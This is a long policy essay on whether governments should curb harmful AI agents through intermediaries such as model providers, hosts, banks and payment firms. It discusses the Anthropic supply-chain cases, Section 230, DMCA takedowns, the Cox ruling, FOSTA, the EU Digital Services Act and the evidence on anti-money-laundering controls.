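Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". They had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access the model after delivery. Their conduct also did not suggest that they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and a deputy told Anthropic just after the designation that a deal was "very close".

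The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California judgment was still in effect that day, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

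On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

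The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, as Judge Lin accepted, but the measures that went beyond this should worry supporters of enforcement through intermediaries. Congress wrote the supply chain statutes to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems, and within a few years officials had used them in a dispute over contract terms. A power to disconnect harmful agents could also end up being used for purposes other than the original one.

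### The power that already exists

Supporters of chokepoints answer that leaving agents alone also gives power to whoever runs them. If nobody can close the accounts of a man who uses an agent to send false invoices, he decides which small companies lose their money. Large companies can buy better defences, and Hugging Face could afford to rebuild its machines, but a bookkeeper with three clients can afford neither. A government that shelters hackers also gains power, because its hackers can attack more targets as they run more agents.

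Even without a statute, a model provider has the power to cut off hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic used that power on the evening of 12 June, and could have done so for its own reasons. Hegseth told the company in February that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, so in his view the unaccountable few were at Anthropic. That is a fair worry when an army depends on a company's product, whatever one thinks of his remedy. If officials had no control over model providers, the decisions would stay with the providers' executives.

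Anthropic accepts that the state should have some such power. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a frontier model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for the same reason. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to put its evidence about Fable in writing and compare it with what other models could do. Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and users could have looked up why they had lost the model. A narrower order might also have been possible, aimed at customers misusing the model instead of everyone with a foreign passport.

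Courts already restrain this power somewhat. They stopped Dart, upheld the NRA's claim against Vullo, and ruled for Anthropic in California, where Judge Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business relationships cannot involve speech. Lawsuits can work even before judgment. The United States once listed the consumer electronics maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, although Gordon sees no apparent military links. The listing barred Americans only from dealing in Xiaomi's traded securities, but some companies also ended other business with it. Xiaomi sued, and the Biden administration later took it off the list.

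But *Vullo* protects speakers, and most harmful agents are not speaking in any sense the First Amendment covers. The ruling therefore leaves a regulator free to tell a bank to close an account because an agent is using it for fraud, which is what supporters of enforcement want. It also leaves a regulator free to act on weak evidence, or to demand far too broad a cut-off, so long as the motive is not to punish somebody's views. Other law may help in those cases, such as the right to notice and a hearing or the rule against arbitrary agency decisions, but the outcome can depend on the court. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process, while the majority in Washington rejected the same complaint under the other statute.

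Motive is also hard to prove. Judge Lin had unusually good evidence, because the president and the secretary had attacked Anthropic's politics in public on the day they punished it. A more discreet official would telephone, leaving no public statement to cite. In June Anthropic received the evidence against Fable orally, and it would have struggled to show that politics lay behind a letter that cited only national security. Hegseth's celebration of the order would have been weak evidence, because he had not issued it.

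A court also needs somebody willing to sue. A payment company that earns $5,000 a year from a customer has little reason to fight a regulator on the customer's behalf, and the customer may never learn that the regulator called. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, could pay for two lawsuits at once and still waited almost six months for its judgment in California. If a bank mistook a small business's bookkeeping agent for the man with the false invoices, the business would probably close in that time. It would need a quick way to challenge the decision with the bank itself before going to court.

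## Does liability make intermediaries block too much?

Liability can lead an intermediary to block honest customers even if officials apply no pressure and the company calculates its costs correctly. Suppose a hosting company has a million AI agent accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its automated test catches 95 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The test flags 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so a flagged account has only about a 0.94 per cent chance of being malicious. If the company must pay $50,000 for each malicious account it leaves running, its expected liability for leaving a flagged account running is about $470. That is more than the $200 it earns from an account, so it blocks all 10,094 flagged accounts.

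With these figures, the company would block any account with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being malicious, because $200 is one 250th of $50,000. It would not consider what innocent customers lose. If $50,000 is also the harm a malicious account does, blocking the flagged accounts prevents $4.75 million of harm and costs the company about $2 million in revenue. The net gain is about $2.7 million, but it disappears if the innocent customers lose more than $273 each. A small business that cannot send invoices for a week could easily lose more than that.

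A better test would help, but for even half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,500. The law can also remove the $50,000 charge, impose it only on a company that ignores a complaint, or impose it only on a company that knowingly helped the wrongdoer. American internet law has tried all three approaches.

### Immunity for what customers post

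Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, sets online services' liability for other people's content close to zero. It stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. To claim the immunity, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else, according to *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a note on a state case by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or copyright.

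An early case shows why judges read the statute broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He received a flood of abusive calls and sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts. A federal appeals court ruled for AOL in 1997, partly because making AOL liable once it received a complaint would have given it a reason to delete whatever anybody complained about, whether or not the complaint was justified.

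Immunity removes that reason, but the victims then bear the loss. In the example, the hosting company could leave all 95 malicious accounts running while other people lost $4.75 million. Immunity also does little for customers blocked by mistake, because another part of Section 230 protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The immunity still defeats claims over fraud. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store. The plaintiffs had accused Google of falsely advertising the store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred their claims but allowed them to amend the complaint.

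Even a company that would win in the end may have to spend a lot on lawyers first. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against rulings that had denied it immunity. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argues that this reduces Section 230 to a defence against liability, when its real benefit was to end bad cases early. The hosting example supports his argument. Suppose the company would win every case, but each malicious account it left running led to a lawsuit that cost $30,000 to defend. The expected cost of keeping a flagged account would be about $282, still more than the $200 it earns, so the company would block every flagged account.

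### Text that an AI wrote

Section 230 covers information from somebody else, but an AI model produces its own text. A California judge issued two rulings on the same day in March 2026 that suggest how courts may apply this distinction. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on law professor Eric Goldman's site, discusses them. In both cases, plaintiffs sued Meta after criminals used Facebook ads to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks.

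In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said Meta's generative AI had produced some of the false text and images in scammers' advertisements. The scammers had supplied the idea, but the judge regarded the new language as Meta's creation and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that scammers had written, and Section 230 barred the claim.

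The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June. They alleged that Meta itself made false statements to get them to buy shares. That was a claim of securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from pursuing it under state law. Even when a company has no immunity, the plaintiff still has to prove a wrong that the law recognises.

Other courts have let claims over AI output proceed. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. The judge said this stage of the case hinged on ordinary defamation precedents (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the case with the law professor Eugene Volokh, the speakers explain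 why they think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) is more cautious and finds that courts have recently grown more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal.

The case of the man who used several American suppliers to defraud small companies with false invoices would involve both situations. His model provider's system wrote the emails, so the provider looks like Meta in *Bouck* and probably could not rely on Section 230. The company that rented him a server looks more like Meta in *Suddeth*. If his agent had broken into a database instead, Section 230 would probably protect no one, because the victim's complaint would be about the intrusion rather than anything a company had published. Liability is therefore most likely to make model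 providers refuse too much.

### Removal after a complaint

Copyright owners can sue online services despite Section 230, so Congress wrote a separate compromise for copyright in 1998. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives services several safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the main conditions. A service that stores users' material must remove an item when a copyright owner sends a proper notice. It must also have, and reasonably apply, a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringements itself.

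This spares a company from acting on a weak automated flag, but its calculation is the same once somebody complains. With the figures in the hosting example, it would be better off obeying any complaint with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being right. A competitor who wanted to take a rival's agent offline could send a false complaint.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, measured how often takedown requests are doubtful. They drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that had reached a public archive over six months, most of them addressed to Google's web search, and graduate legal researchers checked the sample by hand. Nearly 30 per cent of the requests were of questionable validity. One in 25 targeted material that did not match the work allegedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million mismatches among all the requests.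 One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism. Some senders had not updated their software and were still reporting websites that had shut down.

Requests to Google's image search were worse, with 70 per cent raising serious questions. One person sent 53 per cent of all the image search requests, and those were all probably invalid. Without that sender, the questionable share falls to about 36 per cent, still higher than for web search. Most of the other senders were individuals and small businesses complaining on their own behalf. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that people make more mistakes than software on average. He thinks the problem with automation is that it produces too many notices for anybody to review properly.

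These figures count requests, not removals, and a questionable request may still be justified. Google helped pay for the research but did not direct it or see the results before publication. Still, a request about the wrong song is clearly an error, and even a 4 per cent error rate matters when senders file 108 million requests in half a year.

In the first of their three studies, Urban and colleagues interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen services and senders. Most of the services still received few notices and had people read them. Services that received huge numbers had automated the work, and some went beyond the law by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller services worried that they would have to buy similar systems they could not afford. A company that hosts AI agents could face the same problem if people used agents to write complaints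 about them.

### Knowing help

A third approach holds an intermediary liable only when it knowingly helps with the wrongdoing. In the hosting example, a flag with a 0.94 per cent chance of being right would hardly amount to knowledge, so the company could leave the 9,999 innocent customers alone. Cases are harder when the company has received good evidence about a particular customer and keeps taking that customer's money.

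Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, told Visa and Mastercard that certain websites were selling stolen copies of its pictures, and sued when they continued to process the sites' payments. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the card companies. The majority reasoned that the websites could copy and distribute the pictures without the card companies, so the payments made infringement more profitable but did not materially contribute to it. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that the sites were in business to sell pictures and could hardly do that without being paid. His argument resembles the case for chokepoints, and the majority's resembles the objection that wrongdoers can manage without any one supplier.

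The Supreme Court has since set a demanding standard for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies, saying they knew about the group's accounts and had done too little to remove them. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting a wrong requires consciously and culpably taking part in it to help it succeed, and that the companies had given the group no special treatment.

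The Court went further for copyright in March 2026. Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices in roughly two years, each identifying a connection used to infringe copyright. Under Cox's own policy, a subscriber who prompted 13 notices could lose all service. In that time, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of the 10,017 works involved.

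In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices agreed that the verdict could not stand. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. Copyright owners can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use, but not by showing that the provider knew about an infringer and did nothing. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the opinion apparently rejects the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, under which Perfect 10 had sued.

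The music companies had argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if a provider could serve known infringers without being liable even outside it. Thomas answered that Section 512 creates defences, not liability. That reading of the text is correct, but it weakens the bargain behind the statute, because a company has little reason to accept the conditions of a safe harbour if it is already safe without it.

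Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but for a narrower reason. The notices identified the connection used, but not which person in a household, café or university had used it. Cox therefore did not know enough about any particular infringer to have intended to help that person. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would also protect a provider that knew much more. Under that rule, she argued, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who said a more scrupulous provider had cut him off for piracy.

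*Cox* has the same effect on a company that hosts an AI agent. If the company received ten accurate complaints that an agent was distributing pirated films, but kept the agent running without encouraging piracy, a court would probably not hold it liable for contributing to the infringement. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make such claims harder to win against AI companies and online marketplaces. Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, is already relying on the ruling to narrow a lawsuit from film studios. The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

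Hosts also have to worry about trademark law, which keeps an older and potentially broader rule than copyright law, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a supplier can be liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. A host that kept an agent running after learning that the agent was selling counterfeit handbags would therefore be at greater risk of liability than one whose customer pirated films.

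For fraud, the closest guide is the general law of aiding and abetting that *Taamneh* applied. Sotomayor notes that courts can sometimes infer intent from what a person knew. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, can be liable without wanting the shooting to happen. A hosting company that knows who owns an agent and that the agent only sends false invoices is closer to that person than Cox was. A court might find that the company intended to help, or it might follow *Taamneh* and decide that renting the owner a server on the usual terms was not enough.

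Checking who owns each agent would give a host the knowledge that Cox lacked. A cautious host might therefore avoid these checks unless the law required them, like the firms that avoid monitoring their staff.

Courts also have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has detected. Meta told the judge in *Bouck* that it had used automated tools to review the fraudulent advertisements, so no employee had looked at them. The judge found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to leave the job to software. Goldman's site criticises the ruling for saying so little about when a machine counts as knowing something. If every automated flag counted as knowledge, the hosting company in the example would know about all 10,094 accounts and again have a reason to block them all.

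### FOSTA and the closing of Craigslist's personals

In 2018 Congress removed part of the Section 230 immunity by passing FOSTA, which allowed more state prosecutions and civil suits against websites over sex trafficking. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Operators could not be sure how courts would interpret "facilitate", and they could face years in prison if they guessed wrong.

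Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. The section had carried advertisements from people looking for a date or a companion as well as from people selling sex. Because the advertisements were free, Craigslist had no financial reason to tolerate any risk from them, whereas the company in the hosting example would tolerate a small risk to keep an account that earned it $200.

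The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's results in 2021. Prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case by March of that year, partly because older laws on racketeering and money laundering had worked well for them. Nobody had yet won damages under the law. Some of the trade had moved to websites based abroad, which made it harder for American police to obtain evidence and find victims.

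*Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, studied the effects on sex workers by surveying 98 people online and 38 who worked on the street. About 72 per cent of the online respondents said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Respondents may differ from other sex workers, and there was no comparison group. FOSTA also became law only a few days after the seizure of Backpage, so the survey cannot separate the effects of the two events. The Craigslist closure is better evidence of over-blocking, because the company gave the bill as its reason.

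In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law but interpreted it as covering only people who intend to aid prostitution, not anyone whose website might help sex workers. That removed some of the uncertainty, but the personals had closed five years earlier. A new law on AI agents could also lead companies to block too much if it punished them for "facilitating" an agent's crimes and left courts to decide later what that meant.

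### Counter-notices

Section 512 lets a user contest a removal by sending a counter-notice. The user must state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, supply a name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has sued. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice is liable for damages.

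There is little evidence that counter-notices correct many mistakes. The services in Urban and colleagues' study generally described them as impractical and said users rarely sent them. An ordinary user may not want to give their address to the company that complained, or risk a lawsuit over a home video. The procedure also mainly protects people who store material with a service. A search engine doesn't have to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link, so many of the people affected by the 108 million requests may never have known about them.

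Making senders fill in a web form is a more modest safeguard, but it seems to have worked better. Services that did this appeared to receive fewer notices with missing information. A form does not verify a claim, but it can require the details somebody would need to check it. A form for complaints about AI agents could have fields for the account involved, the time of the incident and a copy of whatever the agent sent.

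If a host suspended an agent under a similar system, the agent's principal would have to sign the counter-notice. American courts already look for the person behind an agent in other contexts. In August 2026, for example, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking statute a person, not an AI tool, accesses a computer, though Techdirt points out that it can be hard to tell which person did so.

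Requiring a signature would separate honest principals from many dishonest ones. The owner of a small business can easily give a real name and accept an American court's authority. The man with the false invoices would have to do the same to get his agent back, and would probably rather open another account. The host would need to verify the name, since he could sign with a false one. A wait of 10 to 14 business days would be far too long for a business that depends on its agent to send invoices.

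### Reasons and appeals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users broader rights. A hosting service that removes a user's material, or suspends an account because of it, must usually explain why, state whether it used automated tools and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Larger online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and may not leave the outcome entirely to software. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This rule would have applied to the person who sent most of the requests to Google's image search.

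The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

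Appeals have corrected nearly 50 million mistakes, by the Commission's count. The appeal figures don't show how common mistakes are, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. If a tenth of the innocent customers in the hosting example appealed and none of the malicious ones did, the company would reverse every challenged decision but still leave about 9,000 innocent customers blocked. The figures also don't show whether platforms make fewer initial mistakes now that users can appeal.

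For a suspended agent, the Act would give these rights to the principal, since it defines a user as a natural or legal person. But the agent may be the one reading the principal's email, so a host would need a separate contact for a human. Otherwise, its explanation could go to an inbox that only the suspended agent checks. The explanation also has to be specific enough for an honest principal to answer, without teaching a dishonest one how to avoid the next test. Telling the principal which messages caused the suspension would usually be safer than describing how the software found them.

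The Act would also leave gaps. The full right to complain applies to platforms that spread information to the public, so a business that privately rents a server for its agent would normally have a right to an explanation but not to the complaint procedure. Small platforms are largely exempt from that procedure. These rules would not cover a bank that closes an agent's payment account or a company that only provides an internet connection, because neither is a hosting service.

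An appeal comes after the customer has lost the account, so the best time to correct a mistake is before the company closes it. Suppose the hosting company pauses all 10,094 flagged accounts for a day while a person reviews each one. The review costs $30 per account, clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones and wrongly clears 5 per cent of the malicious ones. The company spends about $300,000 on the reviews and expects about $240,000 in extra liability, but it keeps roughly $1.8 million in revenue it would otherwise have lost. It also blocks about 1,000 innocent customers instead of 9,999.

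A company that earned $200 from each account would pay for this review even if no law required it. One that earned only $50 would spend about $540,000 to keep about $450,000 in revenue, so it would skip the review and block everyone. A legal duty to have a person check before closing an account would therefore most help customers on cheap or free plans.

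## Do payment controls stop wrongdoers, and would they stop agents?

For more than fifty years, governments have made banks police their customers for money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can spend it safely. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious activity to the authorities. The results of these rules are a guide to what similar duties might achieve against AI agents, which have to pay for computers and models and may also try to collect money from victims.

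### From opening an account to freezing it

The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has since extended several times. Banks must verify customers' identities, assess how likely each customer is to launder money, and report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious transactions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). Similar rules spread abroad through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989. It recommends rules and grades countries on how well they apply them.

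Suppose the man with the false invoices applies for a business account in the name of a flower shop. The bank asks for identity documents and checks them, a step called "know your customer" (KYC). Because the customer is a company, the bank also has to look for its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. An American bank generally has to identify anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company, plus one person who manages it. If five friends held 20 per cent each, the bank would have to identify only the manager.

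The bank then estimates what a flower shop's payments should look like, and its software compares the actual payments with that estimate. If the shop receives $40,000 from six engineering firms and sends it abroad within the hour, the software raises an alert. An employee reviews the alert and, if there seems to be no innocent explanation, the bank files a report with the national financial intelligence unit. In the United States this is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank normally has 30 days to file, and it may not tell the man about the report.

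Reporting a suspicious payment does not stop it. The authorities usually need a court order to freeze an account, although a bank must immediately block the property of anyone on a sanctions list. A bank can also choose to refuse a payment or close an account. Otherwise, the bank mostly collects information for the police, who may act on it months after an agent has emptied the account.

### How much criminal money governments seize

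The best-known estimate comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Pietschmann and Walker combined earlier studies and put the world's criminal proceeds in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering. They estimated that governments seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of the money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2 per cent.

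Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. The UN figure of 0.2 per cent of $1.6 trillion comes to $3.2 billion, so the two estimates of recoveries may well share a source, in which case Pol's does not independently confirm the UN's. Pol also concedes that the data are too poor for the findings to be definitive.

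European figures are somewhat higher. Between 2010 and 2014, authorities in the European Union provisionally seized about 2.2 per cent of estimated criminal proceeds each year and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent, according to Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. A paper for a meeting of European justice ministers in January 2026 still put the confiscation rate below 2 per cent, against organised crime income of at least €139 billion a year (Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*). FATF (2025) rates more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness at recovering criminal assets. The seizure and confiscation rates all depend on guesses about hidden income, but even if the UN estimate were ten times too low, criminals would keep 98 per cent of what they launder.

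Getting banks to report more does not clearly help. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared reports and convictions in 28 European countries. On average there were 231 reports a year for every 100,000 people, and about one conviction for money laundering. They assumed that convictions C depend on reports R according to

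C = A × Rᵇ

where A is a constant and b measures how strongly convictions respond. If b were 0.5, for example, doubling the number of reports would raise convictions by 41 per cent. At first the data suggested a relationship of this kind, with b below 1, so that each extra report achieved less than the one before. But reports and convictions had both been rising over the years. Once Jensen and colleagues compared each country with itself and allowed for the common trend, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

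The reports may still be useful. A modest effect could escape notice in so few countries, and a report may help to convict somebody of drug dealing rather than money laundering. Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the wider evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) and concluded that the system helps the police to build cases against criminal enterprises. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of the review, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), American investigators of drug traffickers and people smugglers often use the reports for extra details or corroboration.

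Banks have a reason to report transactions that are almost certainly innocent. Suppose a report costs $50 to prepare, and leaving it out carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100, so the bank files the report. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by the economist Előd Takáts in which large fines lead banks to file so many low-value reports that the authorities struggle to find the useful ones.

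### Fines on the banks themselves

The record of banks makes it less certain that companies with assets respond to threats, as supporters of enforcement through intermediaries assume. Regulators have fined virtually every large American and west European bank for breaking money-laundering rules, and Nazzari and Reuter found that boards of directors were involved in many of the violations. Studies suggest that large fines have little effect on share prices or even raise them, perhaps because investors are relieved that the case is over.

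In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and agreed to penalties of more than $3 billion. Over ten years it had failed to monitor transactions worth $18.3 trillion, and criminal organisations had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through it. The Regulatory Review notes that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme had looked adequate on paper. A regulator can check that a bank has written procedures, trained its staff and bought software much more easily than it can check whether these measures catch anyone. Regulators would have the same difficulty with a hosting company that had to screen agents.

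In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks more by results and less by procedure. Banks would have more freedom to decide where the risks are, and regulators would act only against serious or systemic failures. This could free staff to pursue better leads. It would also make fines less likely, which would not help if banks neglect the rules because fines already have too little effect on them.

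### Crimes that never happen

Defenders of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules reply that the amount of money seized doesn't measure how much crime the rules prevent. A good lock may prevent many burglaries without anyone being arrested. AML rules could similarly make crime less profitable, because a criminal has to pay somebody to get money past the bank.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000, and the risk of prison deters the fraudster as much as a certain loss of $80,000 would. If a launderer charges 10 per cent, the fraudster would keep $90,000 and so goes ahead. If stricter rules raise the fee to 25 per cent, the fraudster would keep only $75,000 and so gives up. The rules have then prevented the fraud even though the government has seized nothing.

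This is a fair objection to Pol's comparison of costs and recoveries, but there is little sign that it describes what happened. Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that laundering has become harder or more expensive. Sproat (2023), in *Is the UK's anti-money laundering regime "worth the candle"?*, concluded that the British rules cost billions of pounds without significantly reducing drug trafficking or the income of organised criminals. Nobody knows how much crime there would be without the rules, because nearly every country adopted them, leaving no obvious comparison. In their review *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) called the system's success in suppressing crime "entirely a matter of speculation", and later evidence has done little to change that.

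There is also a limit to how far a higher fee can deter. Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, models the criminal's choice and takes into account that dirty money is worth something even unlaundered. In a simplified version, let v be the value of a dirty dollar and c the launderer's fee on each dollar. The criminal can either spend the money as it is or pay to clean it, so each dollar of proceeds is worth

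max(v, 1 − c)

which means the larger of the two. If v is 0.85, the fraudster in the example can keep $85,000 worth of value whatever launderers charge, and the fraud pays again.

For a human criminal, v is well below 1 if the proceeds are large, since somebody who buys a house with cash may have to explain how they got the money. An agent needs computing time and access to models, which it can buy in small amounts from sellers who seldom ask where the money came from. So v is probably close to 1 for money the agent spends to keep itself running, and a higher laundering fee would hardly affect the agent. The rules are more effective against a principal who wants to spend the profits on a house.

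### Customers whom banks drop

Banks can avoid the risk of money laundering by refusing whole classes of customer, a practice called de-risking. They typically refuse money transfer firms, charities working in war zones and banks in very poor countries. Unlike the account closures that followed Operation Choke Point, de-risking happens without any hint from an official about a particular trade.

The cost of checks explains much of why banks drop customers. Suppose a small money transfer firm earns its bank $1,500 a year, but the thorough checks required for a high-risk customer cost $2,000. The bank loses money by keeping the firm, even if it is certain that the firm is honest. A more accurate test for criminals would not change that, but a rule allowing a $500 check would make the account profitable. The American regulators behind the 2026 proposals expect fewer low-risk customers to lose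 their banks as a result.

Payment controls also harm people who have committed no crime. Reuter gives the example of a Somali refugee whose bank refuses to send money to the refugee's relatives because it cannot rule out that the money will reach terrorists. In 2021 FATF put South Sudan on its "grey list" of countries with inadequate controls, which made international finance harder to obtain for a country already suffering from civil war and hunger. The journalist Oliver Bullough doubts that anyone would choose to launder significant sums through a country with no effective government (Bullough, in *Systemic rot, the launderers at ‘Buckingham Palace’ & zombie trusts*).

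Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retired woman whose card stopped working while she was buying groceries. She was apparently the victim of identity theft. Somebody had paid a suspicious $10,000 cheque into her account, and the bank treated her as a criminal and closed it. She could not receive her social security payments, and no other bank in Maryland would give her an account. She fought the bank for 16 months, at first without a lawyer, before it withdrew its report on her, and it never explained its actions.

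Agents are an obvious next class to drop, because many of them behave in ways that existing software treats as signs of theft. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person browsing. This looks like an automated attack, but an honest shopping agent behaves the same way. A bank that can't cheaply tell the two apart will be tempted to refuse both, and some American banks already block outside agents from accounts.

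### The spammers' banks

Payment controls worked much better against companies that sold goods through spam email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), a team led by computer scientists at UC San Diego set out to find everything a spammer needs to make money. Over three months they collected almost a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites behind them, concentrating on medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which bank received the payment and who sent the goods.

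Spammers could choose among many sellers of web addresses and many hosts, but a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts the number at three, while Schneier on Security's *Spam as a Business* quotes a report of 13 banks behind the 76 orders that produced payment data. The figures most likely differ because one weights the banks by how much spam they served and the other counts test orders.

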